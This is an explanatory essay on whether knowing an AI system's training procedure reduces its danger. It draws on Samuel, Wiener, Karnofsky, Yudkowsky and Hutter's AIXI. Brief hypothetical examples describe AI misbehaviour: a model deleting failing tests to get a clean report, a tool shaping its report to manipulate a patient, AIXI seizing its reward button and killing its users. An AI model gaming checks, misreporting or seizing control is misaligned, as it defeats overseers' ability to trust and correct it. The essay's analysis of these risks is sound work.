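# Does understanding how an AI system works make it less dangerous?

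## What it means to know how an AI system works

Some people think that because the makers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system wrote its procedure and can explain it, anyone who understands the explanation should fear the system less. Others think that a short, well-understood procedure can produce a system with very wide abilities when given enough computing power, so someone could understand the whole explanation and still have as much reason for concern as before.

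"How an AI system works" covers several different things, and a person may know one of them thoroughly and almost nothing about another. Two claims about whether anybody understands these systems can therefore both be right, even though they often seem to conflict. Kroll, for example, argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable and that people can always examine and explain a software system's inner workings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes leading AI builders who admit that they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them.

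### Networks, weights and training

Ordinary software does something because a programmer wrote the instruction for it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed that feature. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a company that builds neural networks, contrasts this with the networks' abilities, which nobody programs one by one.

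A neural network consists of many simple calculating units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the total. The perceptron, an early design from the 1950s, shows what the weights do. Its output neuron gives 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. For example, a perceptron might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a threshold of 1. If both weights are 0.6, the neuron gives 1 only when both inputs are 1 (0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2), which is the logical operation AND. If both weights are 1.2, it gives 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. Changing only the weights changes which operation the network performs.

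Training adjusts the billions of weights in a large model, which start out more or less random. The network processes an example, and a program measures how wrong the output was. The program then uses a standard method from calculus to work out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next example. People write this procedure, called the training rule. It consists of the architecture (how many neurons, in what arrangement), the objective (what counts as an error) and the method that adjusts the weights. The examples, called the training data, are supplied separately.

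For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the text so far and computes a probability for every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, the error is −ln *p*. The error is zero if the model was certain of the right token and about 4.6 if it gave that token a 1% chance.

The whole procedure fits on a few pages. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, a file of about 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small language model on people's first names. The model predicts each name one character at a time, from 26 letters and an end marker. Giving each an equal chance produces an error of −ln(1/27), or about 3.3. Training starts near that figure and reduces it to 2.37, according to *microgpt demystifying llms*, a programmer's walk-through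 of the file. This means the probability the model gives the right letter rises from roughly 4 per cent to 9 per cent, which is enough for the program to produce plausible names that nobody has.

A model's weights don't change while it generates text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding program picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The computation then runs again on the longer text, so a 500-token reply takes 500 rounds.

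*Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes Karpathy's description of the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." Another blog post, *the annotated microgpt*, claims that ChatGPT runs on exactly the same algorithm as such a script, only at a larger scale. That is about right for the first stage of training and for the drawing of tokens, but developers do more afterwards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes. They train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced outputs that earned a reward, such as a correct proof or an answer that people preferred. Then they build a system around the model, with filters, web access and other tools. The training rule of a commercial model is therefore much longer than 200 lines, but people still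 wrote it, and the engineers who did can explain any line of it.

### The training rule, the learned algorithm and the behaviour

Training produces a set of weights. The computation they carry out is the learned algorithm, which nobody wrote. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that the company's researchers design the rules of training, and the specific behaviours emerge from that training.

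*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) discusses how far a complete description of a network can be from an explanation of how it works. A network that recognises objects in photographs can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code, and after training it has millions of weights. Its makers can inspect every weight and every intermediate result, so in one sense they have a complete description, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) describes how Google researchers had such a network generate pictures of what it was detecting under the label "dumbbell". The pictures contained dumbbells with forearms attached, presumably because few of the training photographs showed dumbbells without somebody lifting them. Nobody could have learned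 about the arms by reading the training code.

A printout of all the multiplications does not amount to knowing the learned algorithm in any useful sense. A commenter under the essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* offers a workable standard, which is that one should be able to replace the dense tangle of causes inside the network with a sparse diagram of a few readably labeled parts, and reason correctly from the diagram alone. OpenAI researchers found an example that meets this standard in a small model whose weights they had forced mostly to zero. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The researchers found the few connections that handle this rule. One part registers which mark opened the text, and another retrieves that information, skipping everything in between, and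 copies the type of mark to the end. The small circuit still did the job when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they cut the circuit's connections. Research that tries to recover the learned algorithm from weights and internal activity is called interpretability, and so far it has recovered only fragments.

Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect the rest to be hard. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short way to say how good a position is in Go, though people have long written instructional books on the game. Recognising everyday objects is even harder to describe briefly, because it relies on facts that follow from no principle and must be learned one by one, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and often held by children or clowns. A network that works well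 in such a domain must store all those facts, and a description short enough to grasp would have to leave most of them out. This argument is about describing a whole network and does not rule out a clear account of one part. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that someone may yet find a way to describe a whole network briefly.

They also propose a test. Anyone who really had a readable language for learned algorithms could write a network's weights directly, without training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the product of a three-day research sprint, comes close to running that test with AI models in place of people. Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the weights of a small network that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout, and two models then translated those weights back into a Python program that plays exactly the same games. On handwritten digits,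 where there is no program to start from, Astra's network did worse than a simple method that compares each digit with a template. The Breakout network's algorithm is known, but the network has no training rule because its weights were written directly.

Even someone who knows an algorithm completely may be unable to say what it will do in a given case without running it. A famous example from arithmetic has two instructions: if a number is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one. Starting from 26, the sequence reaches 1 in ten steps and never rises above 40. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. A child can carry out the procedure, but mathematicians have not proved that every starting number reaches 1. Creel notes in a footnote that some computations cannot be predicted without completing them, and that for some questions about programs no method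 of prediction works at all.

People can also make useful predictions about a system without knowing in detail how it works. Forecasters predict tomorrow's weather without following the air in detail, and doctors prescribed many medicines for decades before anyone knew how they worked. The commenter who offered the sparse diagram as a standard argues that language models are similar. For instance, one can predict with confidence, without looking at the weights, that a model good at chess had plenty of chess in its training data.

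Creel draws a related distinction for scientific computing. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, on actual hardware and data. She argues that a person can have any one of these without the others, and her cases support this. Cosmologists who understood what they wanted to calculate used two standard software packages to do it, and only a comparison of the two exposed coding errors. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, which reading the code would not reveal.

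In a note, she adds a distinction that her scheme needs for neural networks. Functional transparency may concern either the algorithm that guides the learning or the one that results from it. People often confuse the two when they talk about "the algorithm" of a language model. Run transparency lets an engineer explain a past error from the records, but predicting what the system will do requires something more.

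### A route planner, a chess engine and a language model

A simple route planner involves no training. Its usual method starts from the driver's position and works outwards. At each step it picks the junction with the shortest travel time among those whose times are not yet final, makes that time final, and checks whether going through that junction gives a quicker route to its neighbours. Since no road takes less than zero minutes, no later detour can beat a final time. This proves that the planner will find the quickest route on the map for any journey on any map. A person finds out which streets it will use between two particular addresses by running the program. If the map shows a bridge that a flood has carried away, the proof still holds, but the planner can send the driver to a river with no crossing.

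A modern chess engine combines parts that people understand to different degrees. Programmers wrote the code that searches through moves and replies, and they understand it. In most of the strongest engines, a small neural network scores the positions that the search reaches. People know how they trained the network, but they have no short, readable explanation of why it scores one position higher than another. Nobody can reliably predict the engine's move in a difficult position, since anyone who could would play as well as the engine. But a spectator can be nearly certain that it will beat a human grandmaster, and entirely certain that it will only make legal chess moves, because the code that programmers wrote permits nothing else.

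The developers of a large language model know its training rule, but outsiders often know it only in outline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many companies publish little about how they build their most advanced models. The learned algorithm determines nearly all of what the model does, and people understand only fragments of it. They learn how the model behaves mainly by testing its outputs. Tests yield frequencies, such as the share of a set of programming problems that a model solves. These results carry over imperfectly to use outside the test, a shortfall that experts call the evaluation gap, and the same model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. There is also no equivalent of the rule about legal moves. The written code guarantees only that the model will produce tokens, and a system that passes those tokens to a computer as commands can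 do whatever the commands do.

### Capability, propensity, danger and reassurance

Whether any of this knowledge bears on safety depends on what one means by danger. Danger here is the likelihood and size of harm, and it depends on a system's capability, propensity and opportunity together. Capability is what the system can do when someone sets it to a task under good conditions. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Opportunity is what its circumstances allow. For example, a model may have the capability to write a program that breaks into a company's network. Whether it does so unprompted while working on something else depends on its propensity, and an internet connection would give it the opportunity. Removing the connection reduces the danger without changing the model. Giving the model to a criminal who asks for the program may increase the danger even if the model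 has no inclination to break in, provided it tends to comply with requests.

Reassurance here means lowering one's estimate of danger with good reason. An explanation can easily make people feel calmer without giving them such a reason. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) observe that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

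Bayes' rule shows when a new fact should lower the estimated probability that an AI system is dangerous. It multiplies the odds of danger by the probability of that fact if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. For example, a system with a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous has odds of 1 to 4. If it passes a test that 90 per cent of safe systems and 30 per cent of dangerous ones pass, the odds fall to 1 to 12, or about 8 per cent. But if the new fact is that engineers wrote the training rule and can explain every line, and this is equally likely to be true of safe and dangerous models, the fraction is 1 and the estimate stays at 20 per cent, even if people now understand the system better.

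Someone on the first side of the dispute can accept this arithmetic but deny that the fraction is 1. The proof about the route planner rules out a whole class of failures, so anyone who feared the planner might send drivers on needless detours has good reason to stop worrying. An explanation of an AI system can do the same if it rules out a particular way of causing harm, and then it matters a great deal whether it explains the training rule or the learned algorithm.

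## The view that a machine with a known procedure is not dangerous

Some people on the first side of the dispute go further. They think that a known procedure rules out danger from the machine itself altogether, whatever people use the machine for. Their argument has three premises:

1. Everything the system does follows from a procedure that its makers know.
2. That procedure contains no will.
3. Only something with a will of its own is dangerous unasked, that is, likely to do serious harm that nobody told it to do.

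On this view, a machine with a known procedure is not dangerous unless someone asks it to do something harmful. People who argue this way usually accept that a machine can break down and that a criminal can misuse it, but they deny that a working machine used by people who mean well could do great harm.

### From Lovelace to language models

The idea that a machine's output comes entirely from its makers is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) quotes her remark that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The remark concerns originality and does not address danger.

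By 1960 the same idea had become a popular answer to warnings about automation. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), discussed it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). People told him that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, and concluded that a machine must always remain subject to its makers. Wiener rejected this entirely, arguing that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. His main example was checkers programs that improve with practice.

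Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program at IBM, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*) and that, except when it malfunctions, it puts out only what has been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought the only alternatives to his view were to believe in magic or to believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

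Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on an early paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's later fears had turned out largely unjustified. He noted with approval that in 1952 Wiener had attributed the dangers of machines to human "stupidities and shortcomings" and not to any independent will.

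In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer only manipulates symbols, and that its users merely attribute beliefs and desires to it. He accepted that a computer without consciousness may fly an aeroplane perfectly well. But to destroy humanity out of malice, a computer would need real malice, which he thought only a conscious being could have. The investor Marc Andreessen argued from biology in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that evolution made living things fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so he saw no reason why it would ever want to kill anyone.

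In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), the security researcher Thomas Dullien argues against describing large language models as having "values" or "consciousness", and regards a model as only a mathematical function. He does not conclude that such a function is safe. He defines safety as being able to put a limit on how often the function will generate undesirable sequences of tokens. The probability of any one sequence is easy to compute by multiplying together the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn. But in his account, nobody knows how to calculate the total probability of all the undesirable sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and people can hardly define "undesirable" except by giving examples.

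### The program that beat its author

Samuel's checkers program is a good test of what a maker can know. A game offers about 10⁴⁰ choices, according to Burck's 1964 *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, so the program could not examine every line of play. Samuel had it look some moves ahead and appraise the positions it reached. Wiener describes the appraisal in programs of this type as a weighted sum of factors such as the pieces won or lost and how freely the remaining pieces can move. From time to time the program stops playing, calculates which weights would have fitted won games better than lost ones, and continues with the new weights.

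For example, suppose a program scores a position by multiplying its lead in pieces by 3 and adding its lead in available moves. Position A, with one more piece but four fewer moves than the opponent, scores 3 − 4 = −1. Position B, with equal pieces and one extra move, scores 1, so the program chooses B. If experience raises the weight on pieces to 6, A scores 2 and B still scores 1, so the program chooses A. The programmer wrote every rule but did not choose the new weight, and may not have expected the program to switch to A.

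Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play, programs of this kind became clearly better than the people who had programmed them. By 1964 Samuel's program consistently beat him, according to Burck.

Turing explained how a machine can surprise someone who knows its procedure. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the fallacy of assuming that a person who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. If that were true, anyone who knew the rules of checkers would know its best moves. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect.

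He also described a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Someone with the text of the program could predict the reply, but only by working through its steps, which would probably take much longer than two seconds by hand.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark did not rule out a machine that learns, and that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect one. Turing added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any digital computer can learn, the Analytical Engine could in principle have learned too.

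Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine they can build, but objected that they may understand it too late. A driver can see that the car is about to hit a wall and still not have time to stop. People control machines by watching what they do and correcting them, and this fails when a machine acts faster than anyone can follow. Learning makes the problem worse, because designers lose sight of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

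Samuel's account of why he lost to his own program supports Wiener here, although Samuel meant it to be reassuring. As Burck reports it, the program used only information and techniques that a human being could have. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. A person therefore could not check a move by doing the same analysis before the program made it.

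Still, Wiener went too far when he wrote that these programs escape the completely effective control of the people who make them. Samuel lost some games to his program, but it could only play checkers, and he could switch it off. Wiener feared that people might let similar learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Since nobody can train a machine on a series of real nuclear wars, the programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

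Samuel admitted one possible exception to his view, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people. Researchers were already building networks, such as the perceptron, that strengthened their own connections after successful responses. Samuel guessed that reproducing the brain's connections well enough was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds that others had estimated that duplicating the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, though the prices and numbers of cells and connections he prints come to only about $10 billion.

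Samuel also believed that engineers would get closer to such a machine only as they understood thinking better, and that their control over it would grow with their understanding. This prediction has failed, since engineers now build networks they only partly understand. Samuel's premise that the makers know the procedure is true of a network's training rule but mostly false of the algorithm it learns.

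### Tool AI and the reply to it

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a version of the argument that depends on what a machine does with an answer once it has found one. This version does not require the machine's makers to foresee the answer. He made the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes it at length.

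Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software scores several possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's view, the software isn't trying to maximise any single quantity, so it has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

Karnofsky thought that even an AI with the full range of human abilities could be what he called a tool. It would first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given its data D. It would then summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what is likely to happen along the way and which other actions would also score well. An agent would do the same calculation but then carry out A.

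Karnofsky argued that in most software, programmers can separate the steps and choose which version of step (2) to use. IBM's Watson spoke its best answer aloud on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its leading candidates with a score for each. He considered it a category error to say that a tool "wants" something, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to display the results in a deliberately deceptive way.

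This is a much better argument than Samuel's or Andreessen's, because Karnofsky identifies a specific part of the procedure and the harm it prevents. He also limits his claim to tools. He thought an agent with the same abilities would be far more dangerous, and he hoped a powerful tool might help people work out how to make agents safe.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, objected that Karnofsky had described the design in plain English and that its safety might disappear once somebody tried to write the mathematics. Karnofsky had also sketched the design as a few lines of code that turn the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes, predict the outcome of every possible action, and report the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky counted four parts of this sketch that nobody had explained: understanding what the user wants,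 predicting consequences, finding a good plan without trying every possibility, and explaining the plan. Karnofsky knew the loop that connects these parts, but the program's behavior depends almost entirely on the parts themselves.

Planning is one example. The simple route planner in the previous section always finds the quickest route on its map. Yudkowsky noted that a planner that runs faster may guarantee only a route within some known factor of the quickest. If the factor is 1.5, a driver who could have arrived in 20 minutes may get a route that takes 30. For open-ended problems such as inventing a new machine, he expected no planner to come near the best answer. The plan then depends on both the goal and which plans the search finds easily, so a user who knows the goal exactly may still be unable to guess the plan.

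Yudkowsky's strongest objection concerns the display, which is supposed to protect the user. If IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as the tool predicts. After a dozen such answers, the user may ask the programmers to make the tool prefer plans that people can understand. The tool would then have to predict how a person will react to an explanation and choose its words to suit.

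Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. By the tool's measure this is a complete success, since the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing. A tool scored on how good the outcome is for the patient, rather than on the accuracy of its predictions, might also give a false report if acting on that report would lead to an outcome that scores well.

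Karnofsky can partly answer this objection, because he never proposed that the reporting step should maximise anything. A program that prints its scores in a fixed format does not choose its words for their effect on the reader, so the patient's case could not arise in that way. But a printout protects people only if they can check it, as they can with a route through a city. Deep Blue's search tree is too large for anyone to look over. Tool AI is therefore safest on problems whose answers people can check, and offers less protection where they most want help.

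Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. A computer does not ask permission before it reallocates memory, and factory robots do not suggest movements to a human worker. Branwen adds an economic argument. If a person takes up half the time of each decision in an automated trading system, even an infinitely fast program can make the system only twice as fast. If the person's share of the time is *h*, the limit is 1/*h* times as fast, and the owners can raise it only by giving the person less to do. Branwen describes how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first the human players chose most of the moves. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

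Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move towards agents. His economic argument is about what people will choose to build, so someone who keeps a tool as a tool can accept it. But it does make Karnofsky's two steps less reassuring, because programmers who can easily set step (2) to "display" can just as easily set it to "execute". With a language model, the surrounding program determines whether the text appears on a screen or goes to a computer as a command, and nobody can find out which by studying the model.

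Knowing a procedure more exactly can also be alarming. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI, a theoretical design whose equations were precise enough for its creator, Marcus Hutter, to conclude that it would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

### "Just" mathematics

Andreessen's remark that AI is mathematics and code is a deflationary argument, one that denies a system some capacity because its workings can be described in humble terms. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call a common form of it the Redescription Fallacy. A critic argues that a language model cannot have some mental ability because it merely does statistical calculations or predicts the next token. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is just hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think, because it is just neurons firing.

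Millière and Buckner accept that an argument of this kind can be valid, but only if the critic also gives evidence that a system of that description could never have the ability. Using the word "just" is not evidence of this, but research on the limits of what a language model can compute may provide some for particular abilities.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same reasoning to danger in *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare calling an AI "just math" to calling a human "just biochemistry", and include a joke picture about surviving a tiger attack by remembering that the tiger is only atoms and chemical reactions.

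The tiger comparison shows that "just mathematics" does not imply "harmless", but it does not show that AI resembles a tiger. People know that tigers are dangerous because tigers have killed people. A houseplant is also biochemistry, and "just mathematics" describes a pocket calculator as well as it describes the most capable language model, so the description is no reason to raise or lower an estimate of danger.

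Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine more careful arguments against attributing mental states to language models. One type, which they call superfluity arguments, holds that training or arithmetic already explains what the model does, so there is no need to suppose that it believes or wants anything. They argue that this reasoning works only if the two explanations compete and the one based on training or arithmetic is better.

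Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix some faulty code, and the model deletes the tests that the code was failing. One observer says the model was aiming for a clean test report, and another says it was only predicting tokens. Both can be right, just as a person may reach for a glass because of thirst and because of nerve signals to the arm. But the first explanation is more informative, because it implies that the model may tamper with tests in other projects, which someone can check. The second would have fit equally well if the model had fixed the code properly.

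The other type, exclusion arguments, claims that a system lacks something that a mental state requires. For example, Emily Bender and others argue that a language model's text cannot express an intention to communicate, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might still learn to represent what people think and intend, especially when its developers train it further to produce answers that people prefer. They add that scientists still disagree about what most mental states require. Searle's argument is also an exclusion argument, because it claims that a machine lacks the consciousness that real motives require.

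Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish mental states that require little of a system from those that require a lot, which helps to locate the problem with "will". On one philosophical account, a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and affects behaviour in the way desires usually do. A system could have such a state without feeling anything. Conscious experience requires much more, and they think it is plausibly beyond current AI systems.

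If "will" means conscious wanting, a language model may well have none, but a machine can do serious harm unasked without a will in that sense. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Samuel would have blamed the owner; in 1981 he accused people who shared Wiener's outlook of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He may be right about the blame, but the factory would still have caused harm that nobody had asked for.

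"Will" may instead mean an internal state that represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. It is then more plausible that serious harm nobody asked for would come mainly from systems with a will. But whether a trained model has such a state depends on the algorithm it learned, and engineers cannot tell by rereading the training rule. The argument works only if "will" means the same thing in both premises, and neither meaning makes both premises convincing.

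### Human motives and real effects

Samuel and Andreessen are right to warn against imagining human motives in a machine. People want to survive and outdo their rivals partly because evolution favoured ancestors who did. Someone who expects the same of a language model needs a reason beyond its fluent conversation to think that its training produced similar motives.

The superfluity argument is strongest when a model writes that it is lonely or that it hates its makers. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text in which people describe their feelings. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this is plausibly a complete explanation of why a model reports experiences, and that the explanation competes with the idea that the model really has them. A model's claim to hate its makers is therefore weak evidence that it does, and a warm and helpful tone is weak evidence of goodwill for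 the same reason.

However, a system's words and commands can have effects regardless of what produces them. Branwen writes that he thought the danger of tools that plan like agents was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could imitate agents purely by predicting text. If a model imitates a computer criminal and another program runs the commands it writes, the break-ins do the same damage as those of a criminal who intended harm.

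A machine whose procedure is known can still be dangerous, as a variation on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block shows. In Block's version, which Millière and Buckner retell, a machine stores a suitable answer to every question anyone might ask and looks up the right one when asked. A large team worked out all the answers in advance. Most philosophers agree that such a machine would not be intelligent, however good its conversation. Its procedure is also about as simple as possible, and involves no will. But suppose somebody connects it to the controls of a power station, and the team has mistakenly stored a command to shut down the cooling system as the answer to a harmless question. An engineer who fully understands that the machine only looks things up could not know about the command without finding that entry.

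## The view that enough computation makes a simple procedure generally capable

A faster computer would make the lookup machine reply sooner, but the machine could still give only the answers the team had stored. Other simple procedures do better with more computation. Some people conclude that a procedure short enough to explain in an afternoon could one day do most of what humans can do.

This view combines three claims that need different evidence:

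- some amount of computation would make a simple procedure generally capable;
- people can obtain that amount;
- understanding the procedure does not alter what it can do.

Many critics accept that a sufficient amount exists on paper and doubt that anybody will ever have it.

Reading a program does not change what it does, but understanding it can change how people respond, since they may find a weakness to exploit or a proof that certain failures cannot happen. Wiener's warning that people may understand a machine too late was about this response.

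However, not every simple procedure benefits from more computation. The blog post *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, which replies to readers who think a mere algorithm could never become a general intelligence, gives the example of a formula that decides who gets parole based on the crime and a few facts about the offender. More computing power would not teach this formula chess. The post contrasts it with AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself, then learned chess and became the world's strongest player within a day. But AlphaZero could not learn to invent rockets, because that is not a board game it can play against itself. Extra computation can therefore make a procedure general only if the procedure can search or learn a wide range of things.

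### Chess and the value of speed

With enough computation, a procedure that people understand completely would play perfect chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains this procedure, called minimax. The program scores each finished game 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, then works backwards to value earlier positions. A position takes the highest value among the positions that can follow it when it is the program's turn, and the lowest when it is the opponent's.

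No computer has enough power to search every possible chess game to its end, so chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach, usually in pawns. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so a search ten moves deep, counting each player's turn as one move, visits 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, positions. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have needed about eight months for that search at its average speed in the match.

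A method called alpha-beta pruning finds the same best move with far less work. Suppose the program has already found a move that leaves it one pawn ahead against the best reply. It then examines another move and finds that the opponent could answer by winning its queen for nothing. It can reject that move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they can't make the move any better.

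To confirm a refutation, though, the program must examine all its own answers to it. The search tree therefore alternates between levels where the program looks at all 35 moves and levels where it looks at one. Over ten levels, it examines about 35⁵ positions instead of 35¹⁰. The exact minimum is roughly double that, or 10⁸, which Deep Blue could search in under a second. The reduction is this large only if the program happens to try the best moves first, and Hsu notes that there is no reduction if it always tries the worst first.

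With ideal pruning, looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 5.9, the square root of 35. A machine a thousand times faster can therefore look about four moves further ahead in the same time. *How Computers Play Chess* (1991), by David Levy and Monty Newborn, estimates that each doubling of a computer's speed adds 50 to 70 points to a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Under the rating system, a player who is *d* points stronger is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A thousandfold increase in speed is about ten doublings. At 60 points per doubling, the faster machine is 600 points stronger and should score about 97 per cent against the slower one. Both machines run the same code, so someone who understands one understands the other equally well.

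Deep Blue's history fits this calculation only roughly. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine's predecessor, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. The first version of Deep Blue searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The second version had 480 chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match, which it won 3.5–2.5. In three minutes it could search every line of play about 12 moves deep, and it followed some forcing lines to about 40 moves.

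But the team had also changed how the program judged positions. After the first match, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent nearly all its time on the evaluation. The chips went from recognising about 6,400 features to over 8,000, some of them added in response to weaknesses that Kasparov and another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had exposed. Hsu writes of the 1996 match that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice". Kasparov was level with the machine after four games, worked out its weaknesses and won the last two easily. In 1984 Levy had beaten another program, Cray Blitz, 4–0 in the same way, although he and the program were of similar strength.

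Those opponents used their understanding of a machine to beat it. This benefit lasted only until better chess knowledge and faster chips had removed enough of the machine's weaknesses. Deep Blue's victory is weak evidence about general ability, though, because a faster Deep Blue would still only play chess.

### AIXI, a general agent in one line

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature. Chess has exact rules and a clear definition of winning, but nobody has defined the other problems well enough to give them to a search program. Hutter's theoretical design AIXI, which Yudkowsky used as an example of alarming precision, is an attempt to supply the missing definition.

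An agent lives for *m* cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and a number *r*, its reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action in cycle *k*. In the version below, the braces show what each operation ranges over:

aₖ := arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

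It is easiest to read from the right:

- *q* is a program that might describe the agent's whole environment, and *U* is a universal computer that can run any program. The condition after the colon admits only programs that would turn the agent's actions into exactly these observations and rewards. AIXI learns by elimination, since each new observation rules out every program that would have produced something else.
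- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of each remaining program, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A program of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations without discarding complicated ones.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating max and Σ look ahead through all possible futures. A chess program assumes that its opponent will choose the worst reply. AIXI takes a weighted average over what the environment may do, then picks the best action at each of its own turns.
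- "arg max" means that the agent takes the action with which the best plan begins.

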